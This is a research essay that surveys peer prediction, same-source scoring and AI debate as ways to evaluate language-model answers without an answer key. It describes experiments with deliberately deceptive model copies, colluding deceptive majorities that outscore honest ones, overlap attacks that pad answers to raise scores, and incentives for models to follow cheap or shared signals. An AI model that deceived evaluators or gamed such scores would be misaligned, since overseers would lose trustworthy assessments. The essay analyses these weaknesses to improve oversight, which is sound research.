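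Qiu and colleagues also instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to be deceptive, and tested whether the scores distinguished the two groups. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

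A weaker expert is better at catching a liar. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference to its predictions. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one badly misleads it, which widens the gap between the two sources' scores.

The results for individual models were less regular. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive copy on 80 per cent of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44 per cent when it had 3 billion, and 74 per cent when it had 7 billion, so something other than size clearly matters too.

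The method might also have worked only because honest answers resemble one another and most of the participants were honest. To check, Qiu and colleagues tested it with participants from different model families and, separately, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. They found similar trends in both cases, and also with a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, without being instructed to. The next section discusses deceptive majorities, which are a harder problem.

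### Accuracy in different subjects

A model can be honest and still be wrong, so the official also needs to know whether high-scoring answers tend to be correct. Larger Llama models generally scored higher than smaller ones, which is encouraging. Qiu and colleagues also compared each model's average score in each subject with its accuracy in that subject. The overall correlation was 0.50, but it varied greatly by subject.

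| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 0.66 |
| – Biology | 0.82 |
| – Mathematics | 0.80 |
| – Physics | 0.75 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| – Humanities | 0.018 |
| – General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy. The figures for individual subjects are rougher than those for the two large groups because they cover fewer domains. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method detects deception better in STEM because participants' starting beliefs differ less there. The same could be true of accuracy, in which case the scores would probably track it less well in philosophy, where starting beliefs differ a lot.

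The official needs to compare memos on the same question, and averages over whole subjects are only indirect evidence that the scores can do this. For example, scores could be higher in subjects where models are more accurate without separating right answers from wrong ones on any particular question. Qiu and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between each answer's score and its correctness. They compared peer prediction with an AI judge and a consistency-based method.

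| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.023 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | 0.080 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.151 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction worked best with a small expert, unlike the AI judge, which worked best when it was large. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. That expert was larger than most of the participants, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

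Qiu and colleagues say these correlations are low because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That is only part of the reason. If half the answers are right and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that perfectly separated right from wrong would still have a correlation of about 0.8. If the scores of right and wrong answers instead follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.195 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61, and −0.160 to about 0.41. Even the best result would therefore rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

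Since the choice of expert matters so much, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This is sensible for mathematics. For the pause memos, the official would have to choose the expert using other questions and hope it also worked on the pause question. An expert that worked well in physics could score the better philosophical arguments lower, and the official would have no way to notice.

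### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler method that doesn't need the probabilities of individual tokens. They show a language model two texts and ask whether both seem to come from the same source, such as the same news article, whereas an AI judge would be asked which text is better.

Some of the pairs really do share a source, and others combine texts from different sources. The estimate is

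TPR + TNR − 1,

where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs that the model recognises, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of mixed pairs that it correctly rejects. If it recognises 80 per cent of the real pairs and rejects 90 per cent of the mixed ones, the estimate is 0.7. Guessing gives 0 on average, and perfect answers give 1.

This estimates a lower bound on *total variation mutual information*, a version of mutual information without logarithms that equals the average payment in Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. It cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic version has no upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, without assumptions about how the texts are distributed, the number of samples needed to show that the logarithmic version is large can grow exponentially with the amount of information. The bounded version avoids this problem.

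Tests of the method used two sets of translations, seven sets of summaries and one set of peer reviews. For each source text, GPT-4o-mini followed about 30 sets of instructions. Some asked for an accurate text or a change of style, and others asked for distortions or minimal effort. The same model then compared the results, both as an AI judge and by answering the "same source" question.

A good method should score a pair of faithful texts higher than a pair in which one text is distorted or lazy. The same-source method distinguished the two kinds of pair with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the AI judge, even though the judge could see the source and its verdicts were averaged over many comparisons. The same-source method was also more robust to superficial changes to the texts, such as switching letters between upper and lower case.

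But its AUC on peer reviews was 0.544, barely better than guessing. The AI judge scored 0.483 and GPPM scored 0.417. When the judge could not see the paper, it rated distorted and lazy reviews an average of 1.69 standard deviations above the good ones.

| Type of review | Same-source method | Judge with the paper | Judge without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
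| AI, faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| AI, minimal effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |
| AI, results altered | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| AI, methods misdescribed | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |

The same-source method gave lower scores to reviews that misdescribed a paper's methods, but hardly lowered the scores of reviews that changed its results or were written with almost no effort. It also scored human reviews below low-effort AI reviews. Nearly all the texts in the comparison came from one model, so the lower scores for human reviews may be an example of the unfairness Xu and colleagues warned about.

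The labels also reflect a particular idea of quality. Robertson and Koyejo counted a review that enthusiastically glossed over a paper's limitations as a good-faith change of style, and one that unfairly attacked its assumptions as a distortion, though both could mislead an editor. They say their method measures the information a text shares with its peers, not correctness, and recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

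### Ranking models without an answer key

Ranking models over many questions is easier than grading a single answer, because random errors average out. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) applies *item response theory*, the statistical methods that designers of school tests use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. It models each same-source score as the writer's ability minus the item's difficulty. With this model, about a third of the usual data reproduced nearly the same ranking of writers on medical summaries (a rank correlation of 0.97).

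The approach saves money, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. The resulting rankings separated faithful writers from problematic ones with an AUC of 0.967 on medical summaries and 0.938 on translations, but only 0.646 on peer reviews, even after averaging over 100 papers. A government official asking about a pause agreement has only one question, so the scores can't be averaged this way.

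Other researchers rank models by having them grade one another. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) take three models at a time and have each evaluate the other two to find the worst. They reason that an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. By repeating the process with different groups of three, they reliably recovered the true rankings on summaries, multiple-choice questions and dialogue.

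In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents rated one another's answers. An agent's average rating from its peers correlated with its accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on school mathematics problems. Their self-ratings were much less informative. The researchers caution that these results don't validate the ratings on open-ended tasks, and that the agents may have seen some of the test questions in training.

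*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that labels a whole set of questions at once, searching for labels that a model can easily predict from one another. This alone allows useless solutions, such as giving every statement the same label, so the method also requires the labels to be logically consistent. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be labeled correct. Philosophical positions can also contradict each other, but many different sets of positions are internally consistent.

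### What do two philosophical essays share?

The theory behind these scores assumes that the task is the only thing connecting two texts, so anything they have in common is information about the task. For example, two accurate summaries of an article resemble each other because their authors read the same article. But a question like whether utilitarianism is true has no source text for the answers to share.

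Qiu and colleagues' scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics, where problems have no source document either. The problem itself limits what a correct solution can look like, so people who reason well tend to use similar steps, while mistakes can vary widely. The shared source can therefore be anything that leads careful people to similar answers.

Good arguments might play this role in philosophy. Two people who think carefully about the pause agreement may independently notice that inspectors could miss a secret training run. But they may also both repeat a popular bad argument, or use the same example because it is famous in the field. Each kind of agreement raises the score in the same way, so the score would track quality only if careful writers agreed on good arguments more often than on popular mistakes.

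Language models have even more in common that is unrelated to quality. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences people and models picked out from documents. In a typical document, each person or model picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two models had 8.7 picks in common, compared with 4.1 for two people. After correcting for chance, models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as models from 2024 did. Agreement between models and people also rose, but levelled off once it matched the agreement between two people. The models' extra agreement could come from noticing things that people miss, but it would raise their peer prediction scores even if it came only from similar training.

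The same-source method would have a more basic problem with the pause memos. A language model would easily recognise two memos about a pause agreement, because both mention a pause, inspections and the same two companies. If the mixed pairs combined these memos with essays on free will, even a careless memo would score close to 1. The official could make the test harder by mixing in memos about similar agreements, so that the model would have to rely on specific details, but careless memos can contain those too.

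For strategic questions, the official could give every writer the same file of evidence as a shared source, including the draft agreement and a description of the inspections. The memo that misdescribes how inspections would work might then score lower. Robertson and Koyejo's results suggest that this would work only some of the time. News summaries with altered facts scored 0.37, compared with 0.70 for faithful ones, but altering the results in a peer review made almost no difference to the score. A memo could also describe the file accurately but draw a bad conclusion from it.

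None of these experiments tested the scores on arguments about conceptual questions. Peer reviews come closest, because reviewers must judge what matters and how serious a flaw is, and the results there are mixed. GEM scores correlated moderately with one instructor's grades, while the same-source method barely beat guessing. The correlation of 0.018 in the humanities is weaker evidence than it may seem, because those questions had known answers, and a model could be bad at recalling what Kant wrote but still argue well about ethics.

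### How would an original argument score?

Suppose one memo makes a correct argument that no other memo makes: inspectors who visit both companies would learn valuable technical secrets, which they could later take to a third developer. An expert on AI policy might consider this the most useful paragraph in any of the memos.

Peer prediction doesn't reward an author for an argument that the other memo doesn't make. Suppose the expert model initially estimates a 2 per cent chance that the other memo makes the argument, and raises this to 30 per cent after reading the author's memo. The other memo doesn't mention it, so the author scores ln(0.70/0.98), or about −0.34. A better expert would learn from earlier questions that other writers rarely repeat this author's ideas. It would keep its estimate at 2 per cent, and the author would score zero for the argument.

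In their slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that participants have no incentive to report something they know nobody else has discovered. They suggest using a large and diverse group, so that participants can never be sure they are the only one who has discovered it, but they aren't satisfied with this solution. If one of fifty other writers makes the same argument, it helps the expert predict only that writer's memo.

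The author could still get a good peer prediction score by starting the memo with a summary of the usual arguments, since the other memos probably contain them. An expert would skip that summary, and Cooper and colleagues' human raters would give little credit for such "priced in" points.

Xu and colleagues' approach to peer reviews offers a partial remedy. The official could give the expert model a list of the usual arguments in advance, so that repeating them would add almost nothing to a memo's score. Less obvious points could then make up most of the score, as they did when human reviewers overtook the language models. This version would reward arguments that several careful people find and most people miss. But a point would still need to appear in at least one other memo, so the inspectors' secrets would still add nothing.

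The theoretical guarantees don't rule this out, because they only cover averages over many possible situations. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example for the truth serum in which a participant's private signal hardly changes what they expect others to say. If 90 per cent of the group happens to share the user's opinion on a question, a participant who always agrees with the user scores an average of 0.59, while one who reports their own signal scores 0.37. Honest reporting can therefore score highest on average across all questions but still score lower than agreeing with the user on the very questions where most people are wrong.

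Evaluators may also find it harder to agree on unusually good work. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compares 32 language models and reports a correlation of −0.51 between the quality of a model's work and how closely its evaluators agreed. The highest-rated model had one of the lowest levels of agreement. AI evaluators also produced the quality ratings, so the result may partly reflect their biases. If the pattern holds for arguments too, a score based on agreement would be least reliable for the best memos.

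Using such scores for training could make original arguments disappear. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn from a majority vote of their own answers. On some questions, a sizeable minority of the model's answers were correct early in training, but the model gradually stopped giving the correct answer. The paper's remedy is a small reward for minority answers that occur often enough, which would not preserve an argument that a model produces only once. Peer prediction uses a different reward, so it may not have the same effect.

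## What happens when models collude or share the same errors?

Peer prediction pays for whatever the answers have in common beyond chance. The theory assumes that this is what the writers learned by studying the question, but writers can agree for other reasons:

- *Agreed coordination*: the writers communicate and settle on what to say.
- *Tacit coordination*: without communicating, each writer gives the answer that the others seem most likely to give.
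- *Cheap signals*: the writers base their answers on a feature that everyone can see without effort, such as a proposal's length or the conventional view of it.
- *Correlated errors*: each writer reports honestly, but they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data or by the same methods.

Errors that models share without colluding are the hardest to deal with. Suppose two writers assess a long series of arms-control proposals, half of which lower the risk of war. Both writers use the same source of guidance, which points to "lowers" for half of the proposals. Each follows it 80 per cent of the time, and they depart from it independently. Their answers match on 68 per cent of proposals (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50 per cent for answers about different proposals. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method pays each writer the difference, an average of 0.18 per proposal.

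| What the guidance reflects | Answers that are right | Score per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal's true effect | 80% | 0.18 |
| A popular theory unrelated to the true effect | 50% | 0.18 |
| A popular theory that is always wrong | 20% | 0.18 |

The pattern of answers is the same in all three rows, so no formula that uses only the answers could tell the rows apart. Asking the writers to predict one another's answers, as the Bayesian truth serum does, would not help if they sincerely believe the theory. Writers who made no slips would each earn 0.5 per proposal, so two copies of a model that share a false theory can easily outscore two knowledgeable people who sometimes disagree.

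### People in a peer prediction game

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people paid by peer prediction would be honest. They recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, and told them a Halloween story. One type of house gives out gummy bears 80 per cent of the time, the other type 30 per cent, and both give out M&M's the rest of the time. Each player privately receives a sweet from the same house and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays them according to how the players' claims compare. The odds match those in the original pause example, with gummy bears in place of "lowers".

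Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Honesty was an equilibrium under each of the four payment rules.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all say the same thing | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% with everyone saying "M&M's" |
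| Agreeing on either pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% with everyone saying "gummy bears" |
| Breaking a unanimous vote pays | $0.90 | $0.80 | None with everyone honest |
| Unanimous votes pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None with everyone honest |

Under the first two rules, at most about 5 per cent of games ended with everyone honest. The researchers had hoped that equal payments would leave players unsure which answer to settle on, but gummy bears were slightly more common overall (55 per cent), and some players said afterwards that they had chosen them for this reason. The last two rules stopped players from all giving the same answer, but many then answered almost at random.

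Another group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Peer prediction seems to have led people who would otherwise have told the truth to look for a strategy. However, telling the truth about a sweet takes no work. A flat payment gives a writer no reason to spend a day studying a treaty, so this comparison is weak evidence about tasks that require effort. The payment rules were also fairly old and scored one question at a time.

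The repeated rounds make the game more relevant to AI, because developers who use a peer prediction score as a training reward give a model thousands of chances to find which answers score well, even if it doesn't understand the scheme. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes how answers can converge when participants are rewarded for agreeing. Suppose writers have varying degrees of confidence in "lowers" but can answer only "lowers" or "raises", so each says "lowers" when their confidence is above some threshold. If a writer right at the threshold expects slightly more than half of the others to say "lowers", that answer has the higher expected reward, so writers start to give it at lower confidence. "Lowers" then becomes more common, which increases its expected reward further. Under fairly general conditions, this continues until everyone gives the same answer.

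### Cheap signals

Scoring across many questions removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not the reward for basing answers on a feature that varies from question to question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical errors at a glance. If they all grade by length, their grades will agree on each essay and differ between essays, just as they would if everyone had read carefully.

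Suppose the writers in the original pause example say "lowers" whenever a proposal is more than ten pages long, and half of the proposals are. Their answers always match on the same proposal and match half of the time on different ones. Each writer therefore scores 0.5 per proposal without reading any of them, four times the 0.125 they scored by studying the proposals honestly.

This is consistent with Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that no equilibrium pays more than honest effort, because that proof assumes each participant has only one signal per question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown drop this assumption and consider any method that works without advance knowledge of how participants' signals are related. Such a method can't distinguish which signal participants are reporting. If they agree at least as closely on a signal that takes little effort as on one that takes careful reading, reporting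 the easier signal pays at least as well and saves effort, so everyone does better by being lazy. Honest work can still leave participants better off, but only when careful readers agree so closely that the extra reward makes up for the effort of reading.

Careful readers agree closely about arithmetic but much less about conceptual questions, where the conventional view is also easy to look up. A model that writes the standard case for or against a pause will match other models that do the same, and it can skip the harder work of checking whether the case is good. Following the conventional view does little harm if it is right, but the model would get the same score for agreement if it were wrong.

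### When most of the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues proved that a participant can't gain much by being the only one to lie, but their theorems don't cover groups of liars. They ran a preliminary test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but groups of two or three deceivers scored higher than the honest copies.

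A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. It still favoured the honest copies when half of the participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three out of four were. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have received if it alone had switched to deception. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall in every group, even for a single honest copy among three deceivers. Training on these scores would therefore have pushed each model towards honesty, at least at first.

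The two experts come from different companies and may differ in more than size, so the test doesn't show that a small expert is generally safer. It was also a fairly mild test of collusion. The deceptive copies wrote their answers separately, so they agreed only as far as copies of one model tend to invent similar falsehoods. Models that settled on one false story in advance would be much easier to predict from one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest looking for guarantees like those in distributed computing, where engineers can design a network to keep working as long as the share of faulty machines stays within a set limit. No one has proved such a guarantee for this method.

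### Overlap attacks

A model can also raise its score by adding material that other answers are likely to contain. The data processing inequality rules out gains from distorting or discarding what a writer knows, but not from padding a memo with shared details. Robertson and Koyejo say their same-source method could be vulnerable to an *overlap attack*, which they did not test. In this attack, a model includes as many specifics from the source as it can, whether or not they are useful.

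Suppose the official gives every writer the same file about the pause agreement. One writer could fill a memo with clause numbers, dates, inspectors' job titles and the names of data centres. The scoring model will find many matching details between this memo and another one, and the researchers instruct it in their prompt to look for shared facts and entities. A thoughtful memo that discusses only the two clauses that matter would offer fewer matches. The theory also favours the padded memo, because selecting the important parts of the file loses information that copying out the whole file would keep.

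In the closest experiment, Robertson and Koyejo added meaningless patterns to summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, one of which was to insert short codes calculated from the source. The same-source score rose by between 0.03 and 0.11, although the summaries had become no more informative. The method's AUC for separating pairs of faithful summaries from pairs with a bad one fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, so the method still worked fairly well. But these changes were fixed in advance, whereas training a model to raise its score would favor whatever changes raised it most. The score can't exceed 1, which limits the gain from adding such patterns, but a small gain can still put a bad memo above a good one.

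### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Even if no model colludes, the scores are misleading if models tend to be wrong together. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

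Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. They would both be right 49 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is 52 per cent. If they actually agree 76 per cent of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models get 0, and identical, fully confident models get 1. The full version also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options.

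Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. To test whether AI judges favour models like themselves, they had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions were right. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good judges resemble good models, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent from a more accurate Llama model.

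*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Set of multiple-choice results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if different companies had built them on different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

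Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because two people would also share more mistakes than chance predicts. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and the answer key is occasionally wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one test that all 37 models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same one of nine wrong options, while on others their answers were spread about as widely as random guesses. Whether models choose the same wrong answer therefore seems to depend a lot on the question.

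Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched, a task closer to grading memos. They measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating shifts both models' errors in the same way. If it were correct, averaging 15 models would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models would hardly help.

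Shared errors make majority voting less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. A peer prediction score would have had the same problem, because it would have rewarded the models that shared the popular mistake.

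### Similar ideas in open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models' responses don't vary more when the task is open-ended, as the memos are, than when there are four options to choose from. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form just two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses, but they found many less common ideas instead of a second large group. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

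Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to how the original paper measured similarity. It converted responses into lists of numbers and treated two responses as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8. Unrelated texts score about 0.1, but two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic, length and tone, which raises their score even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas exceeded 0.8 between 20 and 32 per cent of the time. In the original experiments, pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this.

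Neither paper measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks, and the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. That fits what Nakayashiki and Watanabe found when models picked out sentences.

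Less common ideas are useful to an official who reads several memos, but they do little to raise their authors' scores, as was true of the argument about inspectors learning secrets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models to avoid clichés made the most common idea less dominant but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Training a model on peer prediction scores would give it an incentive to ignore that request.

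### Using different models and more questions

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using models from several companies helps only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher when they shared a basic design. Models of average accuracy with neither link still agreed about 40 per cent of the time, three times the chance rate. The official could instead measure CAPA on questions with known answers and choose the least similar models. But strong models tend to be the most alike, so this may mean accepting weaker ones. Models that differ on physics questions may also still give similar answers about arms control.

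Asking the models many questions cancels out biases that are the same on every question, such as a slight preference for treaties, but not mistakes that affect only some questions. For example, if every model wrongly treats inspections as certain to detect a secret training run, they will all overrate proposals that rely on inspections, and these matching errors will raise the models' scores.

### Subtracting what a generic model would say

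Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to stop rewarding the conventional answer. They wanted to catch workers who are paid for their own judgements but submit a chatbot's instead. The organiser first asks a language model all the questions, then compares workers' answers only within groups of questions to which the model gave the same answer.

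Suppose the official's model answers "lowers" for all 50 proposals. Two writers who copy it give the same 50 answers, so they match just as often on different proposals as on the same one, and they earn nothing. Two careful writers each disagree with the model on ten proposals, six of which are the same. Their answers match on 42 of the 50 proposals, or 84 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for different proposals. They earn the difference, 0.16, because most of their disagreements with the model coincide.

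The researchers tested the new method on people's ratings of offensive comments and of chatbot answers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On the ratings of chatbot answers, it separated workers from cheaters with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for Correlated Agreement, the method it builds on. On the offensive comments, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02.

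The method works reliably only if the organiser uses the same model as the cheaters. Otherwise, the copied answers can still have a lot in common after the adjustment. Even two sets of answers from the same model kept some of their correlation. The researchers' guarantee for realistic conditions also covers only simple cheating, such as copying some answers outright. It does not cover workers who combine their own judgement with the chatbot's answers.

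Zhang and colleagues assume that the organiser wants people's judgement and that the chatbot's answer is a shortcut. With AI-written memos, every participant is a language model, and the generic answer may be the best available. A memo would get no credit for agreeing with that answer, even if the answer were right. The adjustment would also miss any mistake that the newest models share but the generic model doesn't make.

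### Checking a few answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having a trusted evaluator check a random sample of the work. The organiser pays participants for agreeing with the evaluator on the checked items and pays a flat amount for the rest. The researchers prove that this scheme requires no more checks than combining checks with any of the peer prediction methods they examined.

Suppose the effort of studying a proposal is worth 0.02 points to a writer. On a checked proposal, an honest writer earns an average of 0.125 points for agreeing with the evaluator, and a writer who judges by length earns nothing. If unchecked proposals earn a fixed reward, studying is worthwhile when the official checks at least 16 per cent of proposals (0.02/0.125). If the official instead uses peer prediction for the unchecked proposals, the writers can earn 0.5 points on each by all judging by length.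 The group then does better by being honest only if the official checks at least 79 per cent. Peer prediction makes the problem worse here because the checks have to outweigh the reward for coordinating.

A system like this worked well over three years in a large university class, where teaching assistants could grade a sample of the essays. For conceptual work, the evaluator could be an expert who rates arguments, as Cooper and her colleagues did. The checks would then reward careful work only if careful work predicts the expert's rating better than a low-effort signal does. If the expert also prefers polished writing or conventional views, the models will learn to provide those.

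The writers must also be unable to tell what the official will check. This is hard to arrange with a single question about a pause agreement, because the official can check only some parts of a memo with any confidence. A model could learn to be careful about those parts, such as competition law, and repeat the usual arguments about everything else.

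## Does debate help a judge who cannot check the answer?

Peer prediction rewards models for what their answers have in common, so it can also reward shared mistakes. *Debate* rewards them for defeating each other. Two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

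- Both debaters see the question and state their answers.
- They take turns making short statements.
- The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
- The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the debaters can't both profit by cooperating.

Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and they may even give the same answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If the claim holds, both debaters should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

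### Following one line of argument

Suppose one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might reply that an express service takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. All the possible arguments and replies form a very large tree, and the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters always choose their best reply, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between two strong players helps an amateur see which of them is better.

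Counting prime numbers shows why debate can work. Suppose a debater says there are 173 primes below 1,024. The correct number is 172, but the judge has no time to count them. The debater must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debater then splits that half the same way. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A debater who says 172 and gives correct figures throughout can't lose.

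Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. If a single AI system presented an answer with evidence, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose answers have proofs that are quick to check. The researchers treat this as an analogy, because real debaters have limited computing power and judges make mistakes.

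In their first experiment, the judge was a small computer program that saw only six pixels of a picture of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the correct digit won 88.9 per cent of the time. This figure fell to 74.4 per cent when the debater arguing for the wrong digit could change its claim during the game instead of having to name a digit in advance.

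### Debating the pause agreement

Suppose the official has two models debate whether the pause agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe. The supporter says it would, because inspectors would catch any secret training. The opponent replies that a company could train a model in a rented data centre. The supporter says the draft lets inspectors into rented data centres too, and the opponent says it lets them into only those the companies own. The debate has now narrowed the dispute to one clause in the draft, which the official can read.

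This settles less than it would in the prime number example, where the parts add up to the whole, so one wrong part shows that the total is wrong. If the draft leaves out rented data centres, the supporter has lost one argument, but the agreement could still lower the risk for other reasons. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate may go wrong when the judge has to combine several kinds of evidence. They suggest, among other things, having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they overstated it.

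The opponent could instead argue that the pause might never end. The supporter agrees that it might, but denies that this would be a catastrophe. The opponent says that humanity would lose everything superintelligence could have provided, including a vast number of future lives. The supporter replies that people who never exist don't miss anything. The official can't settle this disagreement by checking a document. Each debater can offer another thought experiment, but the official will pick the winner by intuition, and a colleague with different intuitions could read the same debate and choose the other side.

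Irving and colleagues expected some readers to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, and asked whether arguments could lead people to give up mistaken moral views. They would also let a debater win by convincing the judge that a question is too hard to answer. That might be the most honest way to end the dispute about a permanent pause. But the judge would have to assess such claims carefully, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by calling the question too hard.

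### Debates about a hidden story

Several early experiments with written debates used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns, but these did not significantly improve judges' accuracy (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

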